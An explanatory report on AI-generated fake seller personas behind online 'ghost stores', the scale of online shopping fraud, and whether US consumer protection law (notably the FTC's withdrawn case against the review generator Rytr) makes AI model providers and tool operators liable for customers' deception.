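# AI-generated merchant personas and the liability of model providers for the deception they enable

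## What is a synthetic merchant persona, and who helps put one in front of a buyer?

A synthetic merchant persona is a seller identity that a generative AI model has wholly or largely created and that the seller presents to buyers as real. It may include a face, a name, a family history, a shopfront and a page of favourable customer reviews. Fake online shops are older than generative AI, and consumer protection law in the United States, the European Union and many other places already forbids sellers to lie about who they are. It is still an open question how much responsibility falls on the companies that host the shop, carry its adverts and process its payments, and on the company whose model generated the persona.

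Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers*, identified dozens of such retailers for ABC News. Three of them, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, each offered the remaining flat caps of a craftsman retiring after decades in business. In one advert, the craftsman had worked by hand since 1973 and was closing his workshop the following Wednesday. Denny Svehla, a musician and small business owner in Rockford, Illinois, fell for a pitch of this kind, bought from the site and added a tip. The tracking notice showed his order coming from mainland China. When ABC asked George's Caps whether George existed, a representative did not answer and instead argued that being made abroad does not make goods inferior.

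Another retailer, Aluné, announced that its New York lamp boutique was closing after two decades, with a picture of a couple laying out lamps on a sidewalk. Reporters went to the address, between Chanel and Versace, and found no sign that the company had ever been there. In four nearly identical videos, four middle-aged men recited the same script in what looked like the same garage. ABC relied on outside experts and detection software, which judged the images to be AI-generated. It did not name the model behind any of them, which makes it harder to hold the model's maker responsible.

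### Three kinds of fake shop

Buyers tend to call all of these shops scams, but they differ in what the buyer loses and in who else has a claim.

Some fake shops take the money and send nothing. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) described a network of more than 75,000 web domains that mostly offered well-known brands of shoes and clothing at low prices. Its operators collected card details on a fake payment page. Some buyers then saw an error message and were sent to a second, working payment page, which also charged them for the goods. Most received nothing, and a few got cheap counterfeits. The persona hardly matters here, because a prosecutor can treat this as plain fraud without asking who the shopkeeper claimed to be.

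The shops that regulators in Australia and researchers in Austria call ghost stores usually do send something. They sell cheap goods under an invented story, most often by dropshipping, which Arunasalam and Chu (2024) define as retail in which the seller holds no stock and a third-party supplier fills each order. Dropshipping is lawful and, as Walsh notes in *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*, an investigation for the British consumer group Which?, not misleading in itself, but these sellers' claims are. Walsh ordered from four supposed independent boutiques. Every parcel came from China and nothing matched its description; a "knitted" cardigan was polyester with a picture of knitting printed on it. The order cost £200, and Walsh found what appeared to be the same clothes on online marketplaces for less than £40. Schulz (2026) found a similar markup in New Zealand. *No, this Otago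 grandmother is not sewing baskets until her hands hurt* traced a $107 washing basket to a $21.46 listing on the discount marketplace Temu. The basket was supposedly the last work of Raewyn Thorburn, a 68-year-old seamstress who does not exist.

Because a parcel does arrive, the seller can use the delivery to contest a complaint. One of Walsh's interviewees, Heather Harris, paid £120 for two linen blouses and received what she called "horrible items". The shop offered her a 15% refund if she kept them, then 50%, and then gave her a returns address in China. Sending them back cost her £27, and the parcel never cleared Chinese customs. Her bank eventually gave her the money back.

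Brand impersonators use the identity of a real company instead of inventing one. Crikey described the routine behind a fake site for the Australian beauty chain Mecca, in which scammers clone the company's website, open a blank Facebook page, advertise cheap sales to the brand's fans, and capture their card numbers through a convincing checkout. Fake shops also appear in search adverts. A writer for the University of Virginia found a fake "official" shop for the hair-care brand Davines in a sponsored link at the top of a Google search. An impersonated brand has its own trademark claim, and usually the money to bring it.

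The categories can overlap, because a site can be a ghost store to its customers and an impersonator to the business whose name it takes. Deanna Newman runs a real jewellery shop called C'est La Vie in Ontario. According to an Associated Press (2026) story carried by The Republic, copycat sites took the shop's name and claimed to have premises in New York, Dyublin and Birmingham, England. Angry buyers blamed Newman, and her sales fell. The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* describes what is probably the same Birmingham shop. It was fronted by an AI-generated couple, "Patrick and Eileen", and its adverts later announced Patrick's death and an 80%-off clearance.

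### A cap shop and the companies behind it

Of these, the ghost store is the hard case for the law, and a simplified example shows each company's part. Suppose a seller buys factory caps at $5 each. The seller asks a general chatbot for the story of a cap maker retiring after fifty years, and an image model for the old man's face. A store builder, a service that creates and hosts stand-alone online shops, supplies the site. An ad platform's own AI tool turns the story into adverts. Buyers pay $60 and receive a wearable cap that injures nobody, so they lose only money.

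The companies that developed the chatbot and the image model are model providers. Their models produce the false biography and the face, but the providers see very little of how these are used. A request for a warm paragraph in the voice of a retiring craftsman could come from a novelist, or from the nephew of a real cap maker. The provider does not see the $5 cap, the price or the buyer unless the seller types them in. It earns a subscription or usage fee, which does not rise with the number of caps sold. Providers do look for fraud among their users. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on accounts that used its models for scam scripts, impersonation and translation, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse. The cap seller's two requests are much less obviously fraudulent than a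 request for a script to talk a victim out of their savings.

Many sellers also use tool operators, companies that build narrower products, such as review writers or talking avatars, on generative models. Outsiders usually cannot tell which products went into an advert, but 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* identifies them in one case, because a creator named Harry Chang had explained the method on YouTube. Chang used invented enthusiasts to promote a liver supplement, but the same technique could produce an invented shopkeeper. Chang copied and adjusted a script from another account, made one woman in Google's Veo 3 and a second in the avatar tool HeyGen, took a voice from ElevenLabs, and joined the parts in the editing program CapCut. The video drew 1.3 million views on TikTok, and Chang earned commission on sales through TikTok Shop. Each tool supplied only one part of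 the video, and no part was obviously fraudulent on its own.

The store builder sees more because it hosts the finished shop, with the story, the countdown clock, the reviews and the product list side by side. It can also see when one customer opens several shops from the same template. It earns money from subscriptions and, commonly, from charges on sales. Shopify recurs in the investigations. The Journal's *Never order off this site* found 95 websites posing as Irish fashion shops, all of them on Shopify, and 11 of Walsh's 20 suspect sites used it too. Shopify also hosts many honest shops, so a merchant's use of it is little evidence of fraud.

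Few people would search for a cap shop they had never heard of, so the seller depends on adverts in social media feeds. Walsh counted more than 2,500 sponsored adverts on Meta's platforms for one bogus boutique, Avery & Rose, compared with 170 for a genuine boutique over the same period. The ad platform sees the text, the pictures, the link, the paying account and the complaints. Some of this is public. The Journal used Facebook's transparency pages to work out that only one of the 91 pages promoting the "Irish" shops had an administrator in Ireland. Where the platform's AI tool writes the adverts, the platform supplies content as well as distributing it.

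It also earns more as the seller advertises more. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Reuters articles on internal Meta documents, in which the company projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. That category is far wider than ghost stores. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower, but did not give it. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices in its ad auctions. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

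A seller who doesn't want to run a separate site can list the caps on a marketplace, where many independent sellers trade and buyers pay through the platform. The marketplace sees the listing, the orders and the returns, and usually takes a commission. The cap shop instead uses a payment firm, which never reads the old man's story but knows where the proceeds go and how many buyers dispute the charge. It collects a fee on each sale. A buyer's bank may also notice signs of fraud. Walsh's bank flagged one of the boutiques, Hudson Grace, as a suspected scam, though the shop told Walsh that it was a legitimate business. Blocking one payment account may not stop a fraud. BogusBazaar's operators, for example, could swap payment pages without changing the shopfronts.

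### Deception, and answering for someone else's

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. EU law is similar. Gráinne Griffin of Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission told The Journal that a business may not use false information, or leave out critical details, to get a consumer to make a purchase they would not otherwise make. Under either standard, a sale can be deceptive even if the product has some value.

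That rebuts most of George's Caps' defence. The sale of a well-made cap can still be deceptive if the story mattered to buyers. Svehla's tip is good evidence that it did, since the tip paid only for the story. Mortimer, a marketing professor at Queensland University of Technology, says the story also matters because it explains the price. Shoppers expect little of a "leather" jacket at $19.74 on Temu, but a silk dress that a Melbourne boutique has cut from $209.95 to $82.95 looks like an ordinary clearance, and a price still above $80 suggests quality. In the cap shop, the retirement story makes $60 look like a bargain.

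Small print seldom protects the seller, because a regulator would consider what an ordinary reader took from the page as a whole. One advert in the Associated Press story presented Nola Rene as a 72-year-old Swedish knitter who was giving up knitting. It had the word "advertorial" at the top and a note at the bottom that the people pictured were models, but most readers would still believe she was real.

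The cap seller made the false statements and is directly liable for them. Secondary liability is responsibility for inducing or helping with someone else's wrong, and it is the issue in the dispute behind 404 Media's story. Humann, a rival supplement company, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind the product in Chang's video, alleging that Ambrosia had coached creators through a private Discord channel to make adverts with fake doctors. Ambrosia replied that Humann had not plausibly shown that it "induced or materially contributed to" what the creators did. Inducing a wrong means urging it on, and materially contributing means giving substantial help. A model provider does not normally urge anybody to invent a cap maker, so the argument about providers is mostly about help. The line between direct and secondary liability is not perfectly clear, because one theory under Section 5, known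 as means and instrumentalities, treats giving others the means to deceive consumers as a wrong in itself.

Knowledge matters because almost every general service has some dishonest customers. If supplying them were enough for liability, a telephone company would be liable for every fraudulent call. Courts commonly ask whether the helper knew of the wrong or had good reason to know, although the wording varies considerably by statute. The seller doesn't have this protection under Section 5, where the FTC need not prove an intent to deceive.

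It is harder to say what counts as knowing. Every model provider knows that some users will cheat, but such general awareness rarely suffices. A warning about a particular shop is much stronger evidence. *Numerous fraudulent ghost stores on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), from the Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT), describes how the institute reported a page advertising the ghost store schneidersalzburg.at to Meta, which removed the page. Nine variants soon appeared, with links to the same site. ÖIAT reported those at the end of April 2025, but a month later they were still running adverts and Meta had not replied, even though it had already been warned about the address. Meta's 95% threshold is a more awkward case. A platform that thinks an advertiser is probably a fraud, and charges it more, has some knowledge, but whether that is enough depends on the particular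 law.

### Why the seller is hard to reach

According to ÖIAT's summary, Austrian law forbids traders from misleading consumers about where goods come from or who is selling them, and from falsely announcing that they are closing. The cap seller does all three, but buyers and regulators have difficulty finding a person to sue, which makes the helpers' liability more important.

Many of the shops are only months old, though their owners claim decades in the trade, and they change names easily. Of the 91 Facebook pages The Journal examined, 31 had begun under another name; "Ciara Cork" was formerly "NovaLouise Danmark". The web address of a boutique called Mohony Dublin later led to a shop claiming to be in Gdynia, Poland. Within hours of the BBC's first approach, the Birmingham C'est La Vie declared itself sold out and closed, then traded for a time as "Alice and Fred". Personas are even easier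 to replace than shops. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* found an account that had replaced a boy selling cardigans with a man selling inflatables, who had a similar sad story.

ABC found generic holding companies and overseas firms behind the names. The returns address for Raewyn Thorburn's baskets is in Guangzhou. Bodo Lang, a marketing professor at Massey University, asked Schulz, "How would you even find the company?" New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority told Schulz that intentional fraud is outside its jurisdiction. AAP's *Misleading ghost stores haunting Australian consumers* points out that governments cannot legislate to give their consumers jurisdiction over a business abroad, though they could try to block its advertising.

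The Journal found administrators in the Netherlands for 36 of the 91 pages, and an Irish court's judgment is enforceable there. But an administrator may just be someone the seller hired, and hardly anyone will sue over a $60 cap, even in their own town. For most buyers, the realistic option is to go through the bank, as Harris did, but that leaves the shop running.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission estimated in *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses* that it had received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers since the start of 2025. It issued public warnings about four websites and wrote to Meta and Shopify asking them to act against the operators. It did not announce contacting any model provider, although it did advise shoppers that the web address of a store owner's portrait sometimes shows that the picture is AI-generated.

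## How much fraud is there, and what does generative AI add to it?

The Australian regulator's 360 reports are one of the few counts of ghost stores alone. Better-known statistics combine ghost stores with undelivered parcels and counterfeits, or with all other fraud, including fake investments and bank impersonation calls. People still cite these broader figures when they argue about what platforms and model providers should have to do.

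### What victims report

The main official source in the United States is the Consumer Sentinel Network, the FTC's complaints database. It draws on nearly 180 sources, including other agencies and industry, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Reported losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025, as AARP notes. Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) gives roughly 3 million reports, up from 2.6 million. These totals cover all fraud, and an FTC official attributed part of the rise to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, far more than anyone would lose buying clothes from a fake shop.

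Shopping fraud is common, but each case is usually small. It was the second most reported category in 2024, but reported losses were $434.4 million, about 3.5% of that year's total (FTC, 2025).

Of the FTC's figures, those on social media scams come closest to describing ghost stores. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), more than 40% of the people who lost money to a scam on social media in 2025 had ordered something they saw in an advert. Most said that nothing arrived. Others received counterfeits or goods very different from the advert, often from China, with return postage too high to make sending them back worthwhile. The agency does not say how many buyers were in each group. Losses to all social media scams reached $2.1 billion, but investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of that.

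Most fraud victims never complain to the government. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government entity or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about businesses. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, found that victims reported just 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 20% of scams of $2,000 or more. The $60 cap falls in the under-$125 group. The FTC also collected no reports during the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

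Dividing the $434.4 million by the 4.8% complaint rate gives about $9 billion a year for online shopping fraud. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because people with large losses are more likely to complain.

Surveys avoid the reporting problem, but their results depend on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 36% of US adults had at some point bought an item online that never arrived or was counterfeit, and had not been refunded; 12% had done so in the past year. Someone who bought a cheap cap from an invented craftsman could truthfully answer no if the cap arrived and wasn't counterfeit. In the UK, Which? found that buying a fake product or service online made up 31% of reported scam experiences. The median loss was about £50, compared with about £500 for phone call scams.

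No survey of victims can count the buyer who is content with the cap and never learns that George does not exist.

### How the large totals are made

Estimates of US fraud losses in 2025 range from the FTC's $15.9 billion to the Consumer Federation of America's $148.2 billion (2026), which scales up the $20.8 billion reported to the FBI about sevenfold. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) reaches that figure by multiplying the share of respondents who said a scammer had deceived them out of money that year (5.8%) by the adult population and the victims' mean loss.

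The most quoted figure, $442 billion, comes from the *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025), which the non-profit Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) produced with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud prevention to banks. The report draws on a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets and uses the same kind of multiplication. In the United States, 558 of 2,500 respondents said they had lost money, which scales to 59.6 million adults. At a mean loss of $1,086.70 each, the US total is $64.8 billion.

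GASA's total is close to Gallup's $68 billion only because two differences cancel out, so it isn't good confirmation. GASA's figure implies about four times as many victims as Gallup's 15.1 million, but a mean loss about a quarter as large. Definitions probably explain some of this, because GASA included identity theft, which Gallup counted only if the scammer had personally tricked the victim. Means are also sensitive to a few very large losses. Gallup's median loss was $500 and its mean was $5,578. GASA discarded at least the top 2% of reported amounts in each country, and up to 5% in some, which is defensible but changes the estimate considerably.

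The $442 billion is an estimate of losses to all scams, including romance fraud and blackmail, in 42 markets. GASA did its US interviews in February and March 2025 and asked about the previous twelve months, so most of that period was in 2024. *AI-driven scam stores put retailers on alert* (Dabo, 2026) presents the $442 billion as the amount that consumers worldwide lost to online scams in 2025. Because the article is about fake shops, a reader could easily mistake the figure for losses to fake shops.

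GASA's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) had put the loss higher, at $1.03 trillion. Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%* asked why nobody was celebrating the drop. The drop mostly reflects a change in method. In 2025 GASA stopped extrapolating to the whole world's population and cleaned its data more strictly.

It changed the method again for 2026. As GASA's *Measuring What Matters* explains, the survey now separates meeting a scam from interacting with the scammer and from losing money, asks people with larger losses to confirm them, and checks the amounts against household income. The share of adults who lost money fell from the 23% in GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) to 9%. In the United States it went from 22% to the 9% in GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), even though the newer figure also includes people who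 lost only data. It is hard to believe that scammers lost more than half their victims in a year, so the 2025 survey probably counted too many. The new figures still rest on few people. GASA's worked example for France has 129 victims among 2,410 respondents, and a national loss of €4.65 billion. (The published inputs actually multiply to about €4.56 billion.)

### What victims know about AI

Malay Mail's *Too good to be true?* (2026) warned holiday shoppers of a "blizzard" of AI-generated scams. The most direct evidence on this comes from surveying shoppers. In March 2026, the security software company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 22% said that AI-generated photos or product reviews had misled them in the past twelve months (*Face Value*, 2026). A higher figure of 28% of consumers, apparently from the same survey,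 followed in November (Toneguzzi, *More than one in four shoppers report AI-related shopping scams*, 2026).

The 28% figure is not a reliable measure of AI use. According to CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026), some respondents had received products that looked very different from the pictures, and others had paid on professional-looking websites that never shipped anything. Both complaints are older than generative AI. A buyer who receives the wrong cardigan cannot tell whether the seller generated the picture, retouched it or stole it from another shop. The figure also misses some AI use, because the buyers most thoroughly fooled by an AI persona will not mention AI.

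CyberSec24 reports that 42% of Gen Z respondents had experienced an AI-related shopping scam, compared with 9% of Boomers and older people. Gallup, however, found that people of different ages fell victim to scams at similar rates. Younger people may encounter more AI-related shopping scams, but they may also be quicker to blame AI.

Gallup's respondents said that 12% of the scams in their households had involved AI or a deepfake, though Gallup cautions that victims may not detect it. About 10% of adults reported a household scam, so only around 1% lived in a household that had lost money to a scam they connected with AI. Malwarebytes' figure of 28% is much higher because the surveys asked different questions, and Gallup counted only scams that cost somebody money. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud of every kind cost $6.3 billion in 2025, about 4% of its total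 for all online scams and crimes, again by scaling up what was reported.

### What the sites themselves show

Investigators can look for signs of AI in the shops' code instead of asking victims. Netcraft, a cybersecurity firm, searches suspicious sites for traces of AI coding tools, such as leftover to-do lists and emojis, which human programmers rarely leave in. McCarty Carino (2026) reports that Netcraft identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands in 2025.

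This is better evidence than a survey because it does not depend on the victim's guess. But it mainly catches careless sellers. A seller who cleans up the code leaves no trace, and neither does one who uses a store builder's ready-made theme and asks a model only for the old man's face and life story. Ghost stores may well be the fake shops this method is least likely to find.

The Atlanta Focal's *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026) reports that Scamwise found AI-generated content in 74% of the suspected scam storefronts it analysed. This figure also needs to be compared with the rate among honest shops, many of which now use AI for product descriptions. If 70% of new honest shops do so, AI content is almost no evidence of fraud, but if 20% do, it is substantial evidence.

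Counting fake shops over time doesn't settle the question either, because a single group can move the totals. In Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale*, the number of domains with AI-generated content rose from 165 a day at the start of 2024 to 450 a day at the end of July, and the company attributed the spike to one operator of fake shops who was using language models to rewrite product descriptions. Netcraft's *Inside the 2025 Fake Shop Shift* (2025) explains that overall numbers looked lower that year because one large fraud group had cut back sharply around September, although smaller groups had moved in. Its analysts reported only "early signs" of AI-generated text, images and whole sites.

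### Fake shops before cheap AI

BogusBazaar, the network of more than 75,000 domains that Marx described in 2024, is a useful baseline. Darknet (2025) reports that about 800,000 people entered personal data on what is almost certainly the same network, and that 476,000 of them gave complete card details.

Fake shops were also multiplying before investigators noticed AI-written text on them. Netcraft (2024) first saw product descriptions written by language models on retail sites in July 2024, but it had already recorded a 135% increase in fake stores ahead of the 2023 holidays. The increase from August to October 2024 was 110%, though it started from a higher base and the two periods may not match exactly. Losses to social media scams reported to the FTC rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Losses then took three years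 to reach $2.1 billion. The pandemic had pushed a lot of shopping online, which helps explain the early growth, and nothing in the series suggests that generative AI set off the increase.

This evidence shows that large-scale shop fraud did not depend on AI, though AI may still add to it. Any estimate of AI's contribution has to subtract the fraud that would have happened anyway from the present total.

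### Four effects AI could have

The most common claim is that AI makes each fake shop cheaper. Charles Henderson of the security firm Coalfire told McCarty Carino that "it's the same scam", only cheaper to run on a broader scale. This is very plausible for design and copywriting, but those costs were already low. Gen Digital found many fake shops on Shopify and similar services, which let anybody open a professional-looking store quickly. ScamWatchHQ describes a 2026 case in which Malwarebytes traced six seemingly different storefronts to the same two templates, with new logos and colours. A seller still has to pay for a domain, adverts and a way to take card payments.

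Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* describes some of the work involved in a purchase scam, its term for fraud that uses a fake online shop to steal data and take payments. Scam networks pass visitors through chains of redirects and screen them, so that likely victims reach the shop and investigators are less likely to. The networks also need merchant accounts, which Recorded Future advises banks to identify before the fraud occurs. A language model may help with some of this work, but it cannot supply the merchant account.

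If fake shops have become much cheaper to build, fraudsters should now be copying smaller brands that were not worth the trouble before. Zach Edwards of the security firm Silent Push says this is happening, and Davines is an example. Netcraft's count is less clear evidence, because 100,000 sites across almost 200 brands is still about 500 per brand.

More convincing personas would matter most for ghost stores, which rely on a story to sell their goods. AI offers these stores something new, because a generated face has no original for an image search to find, whereas a search can link a stolen portrait to its real owner. AI also removes language errors as a warning sign. GASA found in 2025 that 27% of adults looked for spelling and grammar errors when checking an offer. The fake Davines shop had no misspellings, and McCarty Carino noticed the wrong web address half a second before paying.

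Confidence surveys can't show whether shoppers in general have got worse at telling real from fake, because people are rating themselves. In Malwarebytes' survey, 85% said scams were hard to tell from the real thing, up from 66% a year earlier, while in GASA's 2026 survey 86% of Americans were confident that they could recognise a scam. To measure the skill, an experimenter has to show people real and AI-made shops, faces or reviews and score their answers. Even if people scored poorly, the experiment would not show whether the AI persona sells more caps than a made-up story with a stolen photograph, which the seller could have used in 2019.

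Netcraft observed fake shops in more languages in 2025, with local currencies, wording and web addresses for Brazil, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. It did not isolate AI's part in this, and machine translation was cheap and decent well before chatbots. Generative AI probably helps more with personas than with product lists, because clumsy translation does more damage to a personal story, such as a Dublin widow's farewell letter, than to a shoe size.

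The evidence is thinnest for the claim that generative AI helps scammers replace closed sites faster. According to Dabo, Mastercard says that scam merchants can now launch shops quickly and cheaply, and that they appear and disappear too fast for traditional warning systems. Mastercard was launching a merchant-checking service at the time and offered no comparison with the years before generative AI. Quick replacement does happen, as with the nine page variants that ÖIAT reported to Meta, but copying a page and changing its name doesn't require AI. Store builders and ad platforms could measure the effect, because they know when they closed an account and when the same seller came back.

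## When does the maker of an AI tool break US consumer protection law?

The FTC has tried once to hold the maker of a generative AI tool responsible for what customers might do with the output. In September 2024 it charged Rytr, a tool operator whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. That December it banned Rytr from selling any such service, but in December 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ban. No court ruled on either decision, so model providers have to assess their own liability from the arguments on each side and the much older cases behind them.

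### What Section 5 requires

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chair, set out the test for deception in the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). The FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their decision, but it need not show that any particular person was fooled. The cap seller's story meets this test. The chatbot's provider is in a different position because its text went only to the seller, who knew that the cap maker did not exist.

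A practice can be unfair without a false statement. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC has long accepted that small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so $60 caps could qualify. When many people use a tool honestly, the FTC usually has the most trouble showing that the benefits don't outweigh the injury.

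The means and instrumentalities theory fits a supplier best. Ferguson traces it to FTC v. Winsted Hosiery (1922), in which a clothing company had falsely labelled its garments as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because its retailers knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held that the company was still a wrongdoer, since it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers. A model provider therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its customer knew the merchant's story was invented. A better defence is that a chatbot is not much like a false label.

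### The Rytr case

Rytr sold access to a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". Subscribers paid $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text, and the company earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. To get a review, a user picked a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried" and a level of creativity, then typed a few keywords, and Rytr returned up to three drafts.

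The FTC's *Complaint* quotes several of the software's outputs. After a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software wrote as a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and received a recommendation from a self-described roofer who had used the company for over two years. Neither user had mentioned shedding or having used the company for two years. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, took the outputs to be the work of the FTC's own investigators, which would explain the vague inputs.

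The FTC found in Rytr's records that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One subscriber generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,200 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

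The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive. It also alleged that the service itself was unfair because its likely only use was to help people post fake reviews that consumers could not tell from real ones. It announced the case as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of five actions against companies that used or promoted AI. The commissioners approved the Rytr complaint 3–2, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting against.

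In the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final on 16 December 2024, Rytr agreed not to advertise or sell any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. The order was to last 20 years. Rytr paid nothing, neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and had already dropped the feature. The ban did not cover the rest of its writing assistant. A general chatbot that writes reviews on request but is not marketed for that purpose would not have met the order's definition. The Commission's remedy therefore did not extend to general model providers, although its reasoning could have reached them.

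The FTC's complaint against Rytr did not identify any Rytr-generated review that anyone had posted. The law firm Kelley Drye pointed out that the FTC usually pairs a means-and-instrumentalities charge with an allegation that someone downstream actually deceived consumers. Here the FTC alleged only that Rytr's users could deceive them.

### The dissents and the reversal

The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) deals mainly with unfairness. Holyoak argued that the FTC had assumed users posted drafts without reading them, though a company that wanted this would be unlikely to offer three versions to compare. She argued that without a posted review, any injury was speculative. She also thought the majority had ignored the benefits of the drafts. For example, a dog owner might not think to mention shedding until a draft brings it up, then remember that the dog has been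 shedding more and correct the review.

Ferguson focused on the means and instrumentalities theory. Rytr had made no false statement to consumers, and its tool, like pencils, printers and word processors, had both honest and dishonest uses. Ferguson accepted that the supplier of such a product can be liable, but only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to break Section 5. The dissent draws support from a copyright case, Sony v. Universal (1984), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for customers' illegal copying because the machines were capable of substantial lawful use. The Court has since returned to suppliers' liability for copying in Cox v. Sony. Ferguson also thought that the theory threatened free speech, since it would let the government ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review in it.

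These arguments became the agency's position after the change of administration. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted to withdraw the Rytr ban, with the company's consent. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* quotes lawyers at Hogan Lovells, who wrote that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify it.

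The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lifted the ban after finding that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5 and that the ban unduly burdened innovation. The second finding depends on the first, since the burden was "undue" mainly because there was no violation to correct. A new complaint that did show a violation would probably not fail just because it concerned AI.

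### When a supplier answers for its customer's deception

The Commission recognised at least three situations in which means-and-instrumentalities liability may be appropriate, and cited a precedent for each. These situations are the closest thing to current federal guidance for AI companies, but some of the precedents don't fit the situations they were cited for.

A company may be liable if it supplies sellers with deceptive marketing material. In *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), a maker of floor polishers and vacuum cleaners gave retailers "suggested list prices" that it knew few of them charged. Retailers printed the list price beside their own lower price, so an ordinary price looked like a bargain. The court upheld the FTC's order against the manufacturer. Judge Kalodner wrote that the agency did not have to prove intent to deceive, although the order applied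 only where the company knew or had reason to know that the list prices were too high.

The cap maker's biography works like Regina's list price because it makes $60 look cheap. In 2025 the Commission said that Rytr had not created deceptive marketing material, though its customers might have used the tool to do so. That is a strained reading of the dog shampoo review, in which the software supplied nearly everything a buyer might rely on. Holyoak argued more convincingly that the users chose the tone and decided whether a review would be favourable and whether to post it. Regina's list prices were already misleading when they left the company, but a paragraph about a retiring craftsman isn't deceptive until someone attaches it to a real shop.

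On that reasoning, the provider of a general chatbot is fairly safe, since the same paragraph could go into a novel. A company that sells a tool for inventing founders and testimonials is more exposed, and much depends on how the tool works. If the company keeps a library of ready-made founders for sellers to paste into their shops, each with a name, a portrait, a number of years in the trade and a closing-down notice, it has written the false claims itself. That seems little different from supplying a printed price list.

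A supplier may also be liable if its product is inherently deceptive. The Commission's example was the Eighth Circuit's *Gellman v. FTC* (1961), which concerned a Minneapolis business that sold punchboards by catalogue. A shopper paid to punch a number out of the board, and some numbers won prizes. The court treated sales by lottery as an unfair practice contrary to public policy, so it did not need to find that anyone had lied. Four of Gellman's customers were prepared to testify that they had given the winners their prizes. *Gellman* is therefore weak authority about deceptive products, but it supports the broader idea that a company can break Section 5 by selling equipment made for an unlawful sales method.

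For AI tools, the key question is how far a product's unlawful use must outweigh its lawful ones. In 2025 the Commission wrote that it is "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive if it has a legitimate use that helps consumers. Courts in the punchboard cases seem to have required less. The order in *Gay Games v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953) covered devices that were suitable for lottery sales "due to their design", and Holyoak's own footnote quotes a case about boards "designed and used primarily" for that purpose, wording that leaves room for some innocent use.

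A general chatbot falls outside every version of the test because people use it mostly for other things. A founder generator has some honest uses, since a web designer might use it to fill a mock-up, or a game writer to invent a shopkeeper. Its operator wins if one honest use is enough, but probably loses if the test is what the tool is designed and mainly used for, assuming that most of its subscribers are shops. A testimonial generator is a little easier to defend, because a real customer may want help with wording, but that defence is much weaker if the tool also supplies the customer's name and face.

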